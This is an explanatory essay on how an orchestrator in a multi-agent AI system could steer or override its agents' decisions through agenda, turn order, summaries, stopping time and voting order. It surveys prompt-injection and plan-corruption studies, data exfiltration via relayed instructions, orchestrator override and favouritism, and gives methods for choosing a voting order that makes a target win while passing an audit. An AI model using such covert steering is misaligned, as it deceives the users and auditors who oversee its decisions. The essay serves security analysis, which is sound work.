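# How an orchestrator can steer the decisions of a group of AI agents through agenda, turn order, summaries and stopping time

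## What an orchestrator controls

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI models, called agents, work together on one task. The agents are usually large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, and each has its own instructions and often its own tools. In some systems the agents divide the work, so that one searches the web, another writes code and a third checks the result. In others they hold a debate, in which they all answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

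Language models need a program to pass text between them. This program, the orchestrator, gives each agent its text, collects the reply and decides where the reply goes next. It is usually a language model itself. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *MADBench*, a security benchmark for debate, that every debate system needs an orchestrator, explicitly or implicitly. There are also good engineering reasons to have one. In the *Magentic-One* (2024) design, the orchestrator only has to pick among four specialised agents, and the chosen agent decides whether to click or scroll. In Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), the engineer Evan Mattson lists the functions that developers otherwise rebuild for each application: choosing the next agent, carrying state between turns, detecting stalls and deciding when the work is finished.

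Each of those tasks also lets the orchestrator influence the result. An orchestrator can end up pursuing someone else's goal, for instance because an attacker planted instructions in a document it read. How far could it then push the group toward a chosen outcome without changing any agent's answers?

A small case helps. A company has to choose between three software suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Five agents advise it, an orchestrator runs their discussion, and at the end the orchestrator places the order. Having read the bids, the agents rank the suppliers like this:

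- The price agent and the support agent put Alder first, Birch second and Cedar third.
- The security agent and the integration agent put Birch first, Cedar second and Alder third.
- The legal agent puts Cedar first, Alder second and Birch third.

First choices come out two, two and one. Nobody has a majority, so something else has to happen before there is a decision.

### One run, step by step

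Liu and colleagues write a debate as (O, A₁ … Aₙ, R, W). O is the orchestrator, A₁ to Aₙ are the n agents, R is the number of rounds and W is the workspace, which consists of the files, emails, web pages and tools the agents can use. In the supplier case, n is 5. Let R be 2.

The run starts with dispatch, when the orchestrator turns the task, q, into one set of instructions per agent, σ₁ to σₙ. It has a lot of freedom in how it words them. For example, it can send out "Which supplier should we choose?" as a request to rank three bids or as a request for reasons not to take the cheapest one. The notation doesn't require the agents' instructions to match.

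Next, in round 0, each agent works alone and returns its first response, ρᵢ(0), which contains an answer, the reasoning for it and the evidence the agent reports.

Then the debate itself. In every round r from 1 to R, each agent reads what the others wrote in the round before and revises:

ρᵢ(r) = Aᵢ(q, σᵢ, {ρⱼ(r−1) for all j ≠ i}, W)

With five agents, each round requires twenty deliveries of one agent's response to another, for a total of forty over the whole debate. Agents don't automatically receive each other's raw tool outputs either, so the price agent gets information about the integration agent's tests only through messages.

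Taken literally, the formula gives the orchestrator no control over this stage, because all the agents read one another at once for a number of rounds fixed in advance. But Liu and colleagues also include routing messages and deciding when the interaction ends among an orchestrator's jobs. When the orchestrator does those jobs, the set in curly brackets becomes whatever it passes on, and it can set R, the number of rounds, during the interaction. The agents may also speak one after another instead of simultaneously, which requires a speaking order.

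Aggregation turns the last responses into one output:

y = Agg(q, ρ₁(R), …, ρₙ(R))

Agg can take several forms. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compares voting, consensus (the agents talk until they agree) and a judge (one designated agent picks the best answer). The orchestrator has little control over the result when ordinary code counts the votes, and full control when it is the judge. Liu and colleagues note that Agg is often a call to a language model. Even a plain vote may not settle the outcome. If none of the five agents changes its vote, the supplier vote ends two, two, one, and someone must choose between a run-off, another round of talk and a casting vote. Whoever makes that choice after seeing the count comes close to choosing the winner.

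Finally, the orchestrator takes the action. In this model, during aggregation, the orchestrator holds the tools that change things in the world, so it sends the order. The agents affect that step only through what they reported.

The orchestrator therefore controls six procedural choices, and changing any one of them can change the decision even if the agents still answer honestly.

| Lever | What the orchestrator decides | In the supplier case |
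|---|---|---|
| Options | Which alternatives the agents can choose from | Whether Cedar, or "keep the current system", appears on the list |
| Questions | How to word the choice or split it up | One question about the best bid, or separate ones about price and security |
| Voting order | Which options meet first | Alder against Birch, with the winner to face Cedar |
| Turn order | Who speaks or votes before whom | The security agent opens, or the price agent does |
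| Summaries | What each agent learns of the others' answers | The legal agent's full argument, or one line of it |
| Stopping time | When discussion ends | After one round, or after a third one that nobody planned |

### What real frameworks leave to the orchestrator

Some working systems fix the procedure in code, which prevents this kind of steering, but others let the orchestrator decide it. Microsoft's AutoGen, the framework on which Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, and its successor, Agent Framework (Microsoft, 2026), together offer options ranging from a rigid pipeline to an orchestrator with nearly full control of the procedure.

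An orchestrator can control who speaks next. In AutoGen, as Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* explains, a language model picks the next speaker after reading the conversation so far and each participant's name and description. By default, it can't pick the same agent twice in a row. The chosen agent's reply goes to everyone, and the process repeats until the program finds that a stopping condition holds. Microsoft's newer group chat lets the developer choose between simple rotation, custom code and an orchestrator agent with written instructions. The sample instructions tell that agent to begin with the researcher, move on to the writer, and finish only after both "have contributed meaningfully", which leaves the orchestrator to decide what counts as meaningful.

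The Magentic pattern, which grew out of *Magentic-One*, gives the orchestrator much more control. At every step the orchestrator, called the "manager", fills in a form called the progress ledger. It records whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is going round in circles, whether it is making progress, which agent should speak next, and what instruction or question that agent should get. This one form, which the manager completes by itself, covers stopping time, turn order and the wording of questions. The pattern has been a stable feature of Agent Framework in both Python and .NET since July 2026. Developers set limits on rounds, stalls and restarts, but otherwise, in Mattson's words, "Everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call."

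Control over what agents hear varies more. In the default group chat, the orchestrator broadcasts every reply and keeps each agent's copy of the history complete, so there is nothing to summarise, at least until the conversation gets too long or too expensive. Microsoft's *Compaction* describes several experimental remedies for that problem. One deletes the oldest messages. Another has a language model replace them with a single summary, and the default prompt specifies that it should keep key facts, decisions, user preferences and the results of tool calls. Developers can write their own prompt. Microsoft's example limits the summary to "the key decisions and user preferences only", which in the supplier case could easily lose the legal agent's reasons for doubting Birch. The developer sets this up for each agent, so an orchestrator doesn't automatically control the summaries. In one .NET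 configuration, the summary can also end up in the saved history, which makes the run harder to audit.

*Magentic-One* describes a blunter mechanism. When the orchestrator judges that the team has stalled too often, it writes a new plan, and every agent then clears its memory of the conversation. The orchestrator also writes the task ledger, a separate document that records what the team has learned so far. In the original experiments the threshold was two stalls, so a third triggered the reset. An orchestrator could presumably force a reset by reporting "no progress" three times, though this is an inference from the design, not an experimental result.

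AutoGen has eleven built-in conditions for ending a run, one of which, according to Microsoft, can be any function the developer writes. A custom rule in the Agent Framework documentation ends the chat when a named reviewer's latest message contains the word "approve", so "I cannot approve this" would also end it. Under Magentic, the run ends when the manager judges the task complete or when it reaches a limit, which is ten rounds in Microsoft's sample code. These limits only set a maximum, so they don't prevent an orchestrator from stopping after one round.

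The Magentic manager then writes the final answer, which in Python is by default the only output the user gets. Users can ask to approve the plan before work begins. This check is on by default in .NET and off by default in Python, and it doesn't cover the choices the manager makes each round.

The concurrent pattern is at the other end. All the agents get the same input and work independently, and the program returns all their answers as a list. Microsoft suggests it for voting systems, among other things. It should appeal to someone worried about orchestrators because it has no relaying and no turn order or stopping time to choose, but it also has no debate. A developer can bring back a good deal of discretion by replacing the list with a custom aggregator, such as the sample one in which a model summarizes all the answers in under 200 words.

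None of this documentation describes a panel that votes on suppliers. *Magentic-One* was a system for browsing the web, reading files and running code, and Microsoft warns that nobody has tested how well the pattern works outside that original design. The documentation is therefore good evidence of the powers developers can give an orchestrator with a few lines of code, but much weaker evidence of how people set up groups of agents that make decisions.

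### Override and steering

An orchestrator that wants a particular outcome can get it in two quite different ways.

Override means replacing or ignoring the group's decision outright. The five agents settle on Alder, and the orchestrator orders from Birch anyway. Steering means using the levers to change what the group itself decides, while every answer and vote goes into the record truthfully. Suppose again that the orchestrator wants Birch. Before the final vote it announces a shortlist of Birch and Cedar. The two agents that liked Alder best fall back on their second choice, and Birch wins by four votes to one. Had the orchestrator dropped Cedar instead, which had the fewest first choices, Alder would have beaten Birch by three to two. (These rankings happen to form a majority cycle, in which every supplier loses to one of the others head to head.)

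An auditor who compares each recorded vote with what the agent wrote, then recounts, will quickly find the override. In the steered run, the auditor finds five genuine votes, correctly counted, and a comfortable majority for the supplier that got the contract. This is the main reason to treat steering as a separate problem. Steering still leaves a record. The shortlist is in the orchestrator's instructions, and Magentic emits its progress ledger after every round, including the next speaker and the instruction. But shortlists are normal, so to object to this one, the auditor would have to work out how the vote would have gone with a different one.

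Steering a decision can be hard to distinguish from overriding it. An orchestrator that quotes an agent accurately but leaves out half the argument is still steering. If it misquotes the agent, it has falsified an answer and is no longer steering. And if the rules make the orchestrator the judge, or let it write the final answer as Magentic does, the group may not make a separate decision that it could override. The distinction matters most when the agents vote, or when somebody compares the outcome with what the agents said.

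Direct tests of steering are hard to find. Liu and colleagues include a compromised orchestrator among their attacks and describe its effect on debate as underexplored. But in their attack on accuracy, the orchestrator simply overrides the agents rather than steering them, ignoring their final responses and returning a wrong answer chosen in advance.

Ordinary differences in procedure can affect which answer a group of models chooses, even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) answer graduate-level science questions and vote on the best answer. When the models could see the votes already cast, the answer that got the first vote won 67.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% when they couldn't. Replacing anonymous labels on the answers with real names raised GPT-5's share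 of wins from 29.8% to 40.9% and the rate of ties from 14.1% to 23.2%. The experiment didn't test whether an orchestrator could use these effects to favor an answer it wanted.

In experiments with models from the Llama 3 family, Kaesberg found that changing the information agents had during the decision phase made very little difference to task performance. But he measured performance over whole sets of questions, which can stay the same when some decisions change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. His results therefore don't rule out an orchestrator steering a single decision, such as whether to choose a supplier it favours.

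Political scientists have studied the human version of this for decades. In the 1980s William Riker coined the word "heresthetic", from the Greek for choosing, for the art of winning by arranging the choice instead of persuading anyone. Its practitioners control the agenda, vote strategically and introduce new dimensions that split the other side, without changing their opponents' preferences. A committee chair with those skills is a fair model for an orchestrator that sets options and voting order, but probably understates the problem for the other controls. Committee members can hear each other, while agents may know only what the orchestrator relays. Agents' preferences also change during a debate, because the rounds are meant for revising them.

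## How an orchestrator comes to serve another goal, and what override achieves

Suppose Birch, one of the three suppliers, wants the contract and is willing to cheat. Birch's most direct method is to change the orchestrator's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer writes. That requires access to the developer's account or configuration files, and with that access Birch would hardly need another method.

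Outsiders can instead try prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. The text could be in Birch's own bid, which the orchestrator might read directly or learn about through an agent's report. The text might also distort the plan that the orchestrator writes before any work starts. Even without an attacker, training may have left a model with preferences that differ from its user's.

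Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, covers 116 papers and describes some slower and less obvious ways in. An agent can pick up a doctored document during a routine web search, store part of it in long-term memory and act on it weeks later in an unrelated session. A tool server, meaning an outside program that offers agents extra functions, can hide instructions in the descriptions of its tools. Chu sorted the papers by the part of the system under attack and by how long the attack takes to show. Only 6.3% of the entries combine slow or dormant attacks with multi-agent coordination, the software supply chain or governance. (Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact figure shouldn't carry much weight.)

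### From one agent to the orchestrator

An attacker can reach the orchestrator indirectly. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small company system in which an orchestrator directs two agents. One answers questions by searching a staff database, and the other sends emails. The database has a public table and a private table of Social Security numbers. The database agent can open the private table only for users with the right privileges. The attacker lacks those privileges and so can't get the numbers by asking for them.

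The attacker therefore plants text in the public table. Later, a privileged user asks something harmless, such as which department Mark works in, and the database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer. If the attack works, the agent also fetches the private numbers and returns them to the orchestrator with an instruction to send them on. The orchestrator gives that job to the email agent, which sends the numbers outside the company.

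Naik and colleagues tested ten planted texts, each in two versions, with five harmless questions and three sizes of database. They repeated each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. They report the expected number of user queries per successful theft, which is the number of runs divided by the number of successes. When the attacker didn't know how the database was laid out, the figure was 7 to 9 for GPT-4.1-mini, 14 to 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34 to 56 for GPT-4.1, depending on the size of the database. The attack succeeded once in all the runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and never on Claude Sonnet 4. They estimate that even at one theft per 500 queries, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days.

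With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the agents under it, the attack needed only 6 to 16 queries. With the roles swapped, it needed at least 84, and in most settings it never worked. In the first setup, the weaker GPT-4.1-mini agent had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator no longer treated it as suspicious. A careful orchestrator can therefore still follow an instruction planted in a document if a careless agent relays it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are probably out of date, but this route of attack doesn't depend on a particular model.

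Sometimes an orchestrator carries out an attacker's goal by following its group, without anyone hijacking the orchestrator itself. In one *MADBench* run by Liu and colleagues, a user asked for an address update based on a file in which an attacker had planted text. The text only asked the agents to read a second file, an ordinary bill. At first, two of the five agents recommended paying the bill. After one round of debate all five did, and the orchestrator updated the address and paid 98.70 to an account the user had never mentioned. A single agent working alone read the same bill and didn't pay it.

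### Corrupting the plan

Many orchestrators write a plan first and hand out the steps afterwards, as Magentic does. Wang (2026), in *PlanFlip*, sets out why the plan is an attractive target. Write it as

π = P(g, x)

where π is the plan, P the planner, g the user's goal and x everything else the planner has read. The attacker can't change g but can add text to x. For a plan with n steps, Wang measures the reach of an attack by

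κ = (number of steps that differ from the clean plan) / n

Suppose the supplier plan has five steps: collect the bids, compare prices, compare security, check the contracts, and vote. A doctored price list corrupts the second step, so κ is at most 1/5. But text that leads the planner to look for "the supplier with the best security record" can change all five steps, which makes κ equal to 1. Each agent then works honestly on the wrong task. These values somewhat overstate the contrast, because a bad price comparison can also mislead the agents who vote at the end, and κ doesn't count that effect.

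Wang tested nine models over 3,479 runs on four tasks: a financial report, medical information, coding help and travel planning. In each run the same model served as the planner, the executor that carries out the steps, and the critic that checks the result against the goal. The attacks replaced the goal, reordered the priorities, planted false facts or redefined the planner's role. GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate, 0.68 on average and 0.90 when the attack replaced the goal. Wang concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable.

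The number can't support that conclusion, because Wang counts an attack as successful only when the critic reports that the plan has drifted or become unsafe. If the plan changes and the critic misses it, the attack counts as a failure. GPT-5's high score could therefore mean that GPT-5 is a good critic. Wang also measured roughly what share of the plan changed, without using the critic's reports. On this measure, GPT-5 scored between 0.52 and 0.57 depending on the attack, while GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, whose success rates were close to zero, scored between 0.45 and 0.77.

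Plans vary from run to run even without an attack, so Wang had two models rate how well the plan fitted the user's goal in 200 of these cases. Clean plans scored 1.0, the maximum. Attacked plans that the critic had passed averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. One judge was Llama-3.3-70B, which was itself being tested on whether it could catch its own mistakes, but the two judges agreed closely. The attacks seem to have moved these plans away from the user's goal without the critic detecting it.

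DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, kept its plans unchanged under every attack. Wang credits the reasoning, but o1 is also a reasoning model, and it was in the group with success rates between 0.38 and 0.57.

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on the planner with attacks on the executor. It combined 84 everyday tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work with attacks aimed at causing harmful actions or leaks of private data, which produced 1,680 attacked tasks. An attack counted as a success if a checking function found that the harmful action or leak had actually happened.

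With GPT models, text injected into the planner's input led to harmful actions in 82.0% of cases, compared with 60.6% when the text went into the instructions the executor receives. For leaks, the figures were 72.7% and 52.9%. With Gemini, the rates of harmful actions were closer, at 88.6% for the planner and 85.4% for the executor. When the attacker rewrote an agent's system prompt instead, these rates were almost equal (85.20% and 85.18%), but leaks were still more common with the planner (76.8%) than with the executor (63.2%). Some of the GPT gap may come from the models rather than their roles, because the planner was GPT-5-mini and the executor was the smaller GPT-5-nano, while both Gemini roles used the same model.

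The planner matters more than the executor even without an attack. Dong and colleagues found that task completion fell to about 50% when a weak model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was the executor under a strong planner, and to about 30% when it was the planner.

In both experiments, planners assigned work and attackers sought harmful or off-target results. The agents did not vote, so applying the findings to a group that does is an inference. The plan determines which questions the agents get and which options they investigate, so an attacker who corrupts it may steer the group before the orchestrator relays any messages.

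### A bias with no attacker behind it

A model could also act on its own preferences when it orchestrates. These would be harder to detect than an injection, because there is no planted text to find and they would be present in every run.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of a mild version. It tests eight orchestrators, two each from the GPT, Kimi, GLM and Minimax families, on tasks that involve changing files and settings. The orchestrator can't touch the files itself and has to work through four agents. One has a risky goal, such as ignoring security problems or carrying out an attack, and the other three are on the user's side. The whole benchmark has 1,890 tasks and 27,826 valid runs.

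In some tasks, one agent came from the orchestrator's own model family and the other three came from other families. The agent from the orchestrator's family got more than an even share of the work, by 21.4 percentage points when it was the same model as the orchestrator and by 19.7 points when it was a larger or smaller model from the family.

The count goes by the agent's true family, whatever label it carried, so the result doesn't necessarily show favouritism toward a label. Mao and colleagues moved the relative between the four slots, so its place in the list can't explain the result either. The orchestrators may have recognised a familiar style, gone by the label where it was accurate, or judged the relative to be better at the work. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

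The effect of labels is a separate and less reliable result. When the labels identified family correctly, the orchestrator obtained the risky agent's response in 25.9% of tasks. When they were reversed, so that relatives were labeled as outsiders and outsiders as relatives, it did so in 74.6%. The risky response determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. Mao and colleagues attribute the change to the labels, but the models changed too. In one of their examples, the true labels go with a mixed group and the reversed ones with four copies of a single model. Labels may well matter a lot, but this comparison can't show how much.

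An orchestrator that favors agents that run on its own model could help the supplier Birch win without aiming to. Suppose the security agent, which prefers Birch, runs on the orchestrator's model and the other four agents don't. The security agent may then get more of the follow-up questions, even though nobody planned it and every answer on the record is genuine. An orchestrator that aimed to get a particular supplier chosen would be a more serious problem, but this experiment doesn't test for that.

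Mao and colleagues also found that orchestrators are bad at dropping an agent that has turned out to be wrong. When another agent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on the advice in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of orchestrator and software (range 48.0% to 100%). So an attacker who controls one agent may get much of what they want from an uncompromised orchestrator.

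### What a full takeover achieved

*MADBench* comes closest to directly comparing control of the agents with control of the orchestrator. Liu and colleagues ran five agents and an orchestrator, all on GPT-4o, with one round of debate. The full benchmark has 356 tasks: 200 questions, 56 office jobs involving things like email and bank accounts, and 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse. Combined with the different attacks, these make 3,958 test cases. The comparison between controlling the agents and controlling the orchestrator uses 100 of the questions.

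The attack success rate is the share of questions that the system gets wrong under attack, out of those it answers correctly without an attack.

| What the attacker controls | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent of five | 14.81% |
| Two agents, pushing the same wrong answer | 16.98% |
| Three agents, pushing the same wrong answer | 28.30% |
| Three agents, each with its own wrong answer | 11.32% |
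| Three agents, telling different agents different things | 5.66% |
| The orchestrator | 100% |

The percentages come from small samples; 28.30%, for example, works out at 15 questions out of 53. Liu and colleagues tested a single compromised agent twice, once under the instructions for colluding agents and once under those for independent ones. A lone agent has nobody to collude with, so the two rates should be similar, but they were 14.81% and 7.55%, a difference of about four questions. Small gaps in the table could therefore easily be noise, though the gap between 28.30% and 100% is clearly too large for that.

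The 100% comes from an override that Liu and colleagues wrote into the orchestrator's prompt. The debate ran as usual, and the orchestrator then discarded the answers. The result shows that GPT-4o obeys an instruction to do this. It also confirms that whoever writes the final answer can write anything, but that was true by design, so the result provides no evidence about steering.

One other version of the attack did work through the agents. The orchestrator added a line to their instructions that sent them to a file they weren't authorised to read. Unauthorised reads or writes occurred in every task under the compromised orchestrator, but the orchestrator could make the writes itself, and the figure doesn't separate them from reads, so it isn't clear how often the agents obeyed. A further version gave the agents irrelevant calculations to do, and the median run used 81% more text than normal.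 In both versions the orchestrator misused its power to word the task, but it wasn't trying to change a group's decision.

Three colluding agents, a majority of the group, managed only 28.30% because they persuaded almost no honest agents and the orchestrator judged the agents' evidence itself instead of counting votes. At most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one during the debate, and adding a second or third round made little difference. In one run, the question was which American had won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics, and an attacker had given three of the five agents fabricated documents naming John Clarke. The orchestrator received three reports for Clarke and two for John Clauser, noticed that no reliable source supported Clarke, and correctly answered Clauser.

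The honest orchestrator also overruled its majority, and that protected the system. A rule forcing the orchestrator to follow the majority would have removed the power that produced the 100% result, but would also have let the attacker decide this question. Removing the orchestrator's discretion therefore doesn't necessarily make the system safer.

In another run, three colluding agents succeeded without persuading the two honest ones. The question was which film came first in an all-time box-office table. The honest agents correctly answered Avatar, while the colluding agents insisted on Avengers: Endgame. By the end of the debate the honest agents had become unsure of Avatar, and the orchestrator went with the three that sounded certain. This suggests that an orchestrator that wanted to steer the group might only need to make the honest agents hesitate.

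Colluding agents succeeded much less often with newer models. With three colluders out of five agents, the attack success rate was 28.30% for GPT-4o, 6.90% for GPT-5 and 3.28% for GPT-6 Astra. Unauthorised reads and writes also fell, from 49% of tasks to 12% and then 7%. The orchestrator and all the agents ran on the same model each time, so the improvement could come from honest agents that are harder to sway, an orchestrator that judges evidence better, or colluders that are less willing to lie.

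Liu and colleagues report results for a compromised orchestrator only with GPT-4o, and these model-by-model figures don't apply to that case. Better agents wouldn't help, because the compromised orchestrator discards what they write. A newer model used as the orchestrator might refuse the malicious instruction, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one.

### Why steer when override works every time?

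Comparing the output with the agents' answers is enough to catch an override, but nobody in the *MADBench* experiment did this. Wang includes the risk of detection in the attacker's goal, which is to move the plan as far as possible from the clean one while the critic still reports that the plan is aligned. An override ignores that constraint, but an attacker who expects an audit has to satisfy it, and a good way to do so is to get the agents to vote for the decision the attacker wants. The record will then also contain arguments for the decision, because the agents who backed Birch will have written down their reasons.

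Steering may also be the orchestrator's only option. If ordinary code counts the votes and a person places the order, the orchestrator cannot substitute its own answer, but it can still draw up the shortlist and decide who speaks first.

A single override might go unnoticed, but an attacker who overrode a company's software purchases every month would give an auditor many chances to find a mismatch. A model with a lasting preference of its own would face this risk in every run, so it could achieve more through small pushes that sometimes fail than through one certain win followed by removal.

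Override's great advantage is that it takes no skill. To steer the supplier vote with a shortlist, the orchestrator has to know or guess the agents' rankings, because if it drops the wrong rival, Birch loses the contract. Some groups are also hard to steer. If all five agents rank Alder first and vote accordingly, Birch can't win a majority vote in any order while Alder is on the ballot.

An attacker would have little reason to steer the agents' votes when nobody compares the outcome with them, or when the damage is done before anyone could. A user who sees only the final answer, as under Magentic's Python defaults, can't make that comparison. Payments and leaks take only seconds. In *OMNI-LEAK*, the attacker wanted the numbers sent in an email, which didn't involve a vote.

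## The order in which options are voted on

When a group has more than two options, an orchestrator can split the decision into a series of smaller votes and choose which options are voted on first. In the supplier case, the orchestrator can make any of the three bidders win the contract just by choosing the order.

Alder beats Birch by three votes to two, Birch beats Cedar by four to one, and Cedar beats Alder by three to two, so the agents' rankings form a majority cycle. No option beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, which means there is no Condorcet winner. Each agent's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the votes are combined. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) builds a cycle from only three raters, with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B.

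Suppose the orchestrator wants Birch. It first puts Alder against Cedar, and Cedar wins by three to two. It then puts Birch against Cedar, and Birch wins by four to one. To get Cedar, it would start with Alder against Birch, and to get Alder, it would start with Birch against Cedar. Whichever supplier enters last wins, because the first vote eliminates the only one that could beat it.

The evidence that an orchestrator could steer a group by choosing the voting order is mostly mathematical. The theorems hold for any voters with fixed rankings, whether people or programs. The experiments on language models measured order effects that arise without an attacker, and none of them had a hostile orchestrator choose the order of a group's votes.

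### Two procedures

Political scientists call the method in that example the amendment procedure. The group votes between the first two options, then between the winner and the third, and so on until it has voted on every option. The US Congress and the British and Swedish parliaments use it. Many other European parliaments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, use the successive procedure, in which the group votes to accept or reject one option at a time. Voting ends once the group accepts an option. If it rejects all the others, the last option wins.

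*Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studies both procedures under sincere voting, where voters follow their own rankings at every step and don't plan ahead. In the amendment procedure, a sincere agent votes for whichever of the two options it prefers. In the successive procedure, it accepts an option only if it prefers that option to every option still to come.

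The two procedures behave very differently when there is a Condorcet winner. Take five agents and three options, A, B and C:

- Two agents rank them A > B > C.
- Two agents rank them C > B > A.
- One agent ranks them B > A > C.

B beats both A and C by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, even though only one agent ranks it first. Under the amendment procedure, B wins in every voting order because it wins every vote it enters.

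Under the successive procedure, the orchestrator can defeat B by putting it first. Only one agent prefers B to both of the others, so the group rejects it by four to one. A then beats C by three to two and wins. If the orchestrator puts A first instead, the group rejects it because only two agents rank it highest, and B then beats C. Bredereck and colleagues note that a Condorcet winner is sure to win under the successive procedure only if it is in one of the last two places.

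A language model asked "Do we accept B?" might say yes because B is good enough, without comparing it to the options that haven't come up yet. B could then win even when it is voted on first. Barberà and Gerber (2017) note in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* that, even for people, it isn't obvious what non-strategic voting means in the successive procedure.

### How to find an order that works

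With three options, an orchestrator can simply try all six orders on paper. For longer lists under the amendment procedure, there is a general method, which assumes sincere voting and no ties:

1. Start a list with the target, the option the orchestrator wants to win.
2. Add every option that the target beats head to head.
3. Add every option that something already on the list beats, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.
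4. Hold the votes in reverse order, so that the target enters last.

It works because every option except the target was added to the list because an earlier option beats it. In the reversed order, that stronger option comes later, so each remaining option is eventually compared with one that beats it, until only the target is left.

If some options never make the list, no voting order can make the target win. Each missing option beats everything on the list, so once one of them has entered the vote, only another missing option can defeat it. The method therefore succeeds exactly when a chain of majority wins leads from the target to every other option. Theorists call the set of options that meet this condition the top cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member.

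A chain of wins can lead somewhere quite bad. Here are three agents and four options, in an example that Barberà and Gerber use for a related point:

- Agent 1 ranks them Y > X > W > Z.
- Agent 2 ranks them W > Z > Y > X.
- Agent 3 ranks them Z > Y > X > W.

Suppose all three agents in a group prefer Y to X, but X beats W, W beats Z and Z beats Y, each by two votes to one. An orchestrator that wants X starts with Y against Z, which Z wins. W then beats Z, and X beats W. The group has chosen X even though every member prefers Y. The log contains three correctly counted majority votes, but none of them was between X and Y.

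A computer can work out such an order almost instantly. Bredereck and colleagues give an algorithm for the amendment procedure whose running time grows in proportion to nm² + m³, where n is the number of voters and m the number of options. For five agents and twenty options, that expression equals 10,000. Their algorithm for the successive procedure is even faster, with a running time that grows in proportion to nm². It puts the target last, then repeatedly adds to the front an option that a majority doesn't prefer to everything behind it. If no such option is left before the list is complete, the target can't win.

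The harder part is learning how the agents rank the options, but an orchestrator can ask each agent for a full ranking in the first round and present the request as routine. Bredereck and colleagues show that when the orchestrator has only partial rankings, deciding whether a given option could still win is NP-complete for both procedures, even if the order of votes is already fixed. This means that no known method is fast on every large case. It offers a small panel little protection, because the problem can be solved quickly when there are few options and every agent has one vote.

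Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, extends the analysis to an attacker who keeps the order fixed and adds or removes options or voters. Working out which options to add or remove is again easy to compute under the amendment procedure. It is hard in general under the successive procedure, though again that matters little for a shortlist of five. Yang also studies a stricter version of the amendment procedure, in which each option in turn wins if it beats every option after it in the order and drops out otherwise. For any given order, the winner under this version is either the winner under the ordinary amendment procedure or an option that a majority prefers to it. In the supplier case, the order Alder, Birch, Cedar would give the contract to Birch instead of Cedar. An orchestrator could still get any of the three by changing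 the order.

### Agents that look ahead

All of this assumes that the agents vote for the option they prefer in each vote, without considering how the result affects later votes. Barberà and Gerber study voters who know one another's rankings and the order of votes, and who reason backwards from the last vote.

Suppose the agents vote on Alder, Birch and Cedar in that order under the amendment procedure. The price agent likes Alder best and Cedar least. It can see that if Alder wins the first vote, Cedar will win the second, so it votes for Birch. The support agent also votes for Birch, and Birch wins the contract. If the agents had voted sincerely, Cedar would have won.

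The table shows the winner for three of the six possible orders.

| Order of votes | Amendment, sincere agents | Amendment, strategic agents | Successive, sincere agents | Successive, strategic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch, Cedar | Cedar | Birch | Birch | Alder |
| Birch, Cedar, Alder | Alder | Cedar | Cedar | Birch |
| Cedar, Alder, Birch | Birch | Alder | Alder | Cedar |

In a cycle, the orchestrator can still make any of the three suppliers win when agents vote strategically, since each column contains all three, but the order it needs changes. An orchestrator that wants Birch and puts it last gets Birch from sincere agents and Alder from strategic ones, so if it misjudges how its agents vote, the contract may well go to a rival supplier. Barberà and Gerber prove that with strategic voters, simple majorities and no ties, if any order makes an option win, then some order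 that puts that option first does too.

Foresight helps more when a Condorcet winner exists. In the A, B, C example, strategic agents would see that rejecting B leads to A. Three of them prefer B to A, so they would accept B at once. Barberà and Gerber show that, with strategic voters, the order makes no difference under either procedure if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. When there isn't one, the successive procedure gives whoever sets the order at least as many possible winners as the amendment procedure, and sometimes more. In the W, X, Y, Z example, strategic agents would never choose X under the amendment procedure, but they would under the successive procedure with the order X, W, Z, Y.

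Barberà and Gerber found that requiring a larger majority helps less than one would hope. One of their examples uses the same rankings as the supplier case. Under the amendment procedure with strategic voters, a threshold of three votes out of five lets the orchestrator get any of the three suppliers chosen. A threshold of four rules out Cedar but leaves Alder and Birch. With a threshold of five, all three are possible again, because no supplier ever gets five votes against another, and under the rules of their model the later option then stays in by default. Simple majority most often makes the order irrelevant, but when the order matters, no threshold is always the safest.

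Whether language-model agents vote strategically probably depends on what they know about later votes. An agent that is asked "Alder or Birch?" and isn't told about a later vote cannot reason backwards from it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) argue in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that people also have little choice but to vote sincerely when the chair introduces each option only after the previous vote. An orchestrator can therefore keep its agents voting sincerely by not telling them the order of the votes in advance.

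### When the orchestrator can write new proposals

A list of three suppliers limits what the orchestrator can achieve. But suppose the group is negotiating the contract's price and length, and the orchestrator can draft as many versions as it likes. Each version is then a point on a plane, and each agent prefers points closer to its ideal.

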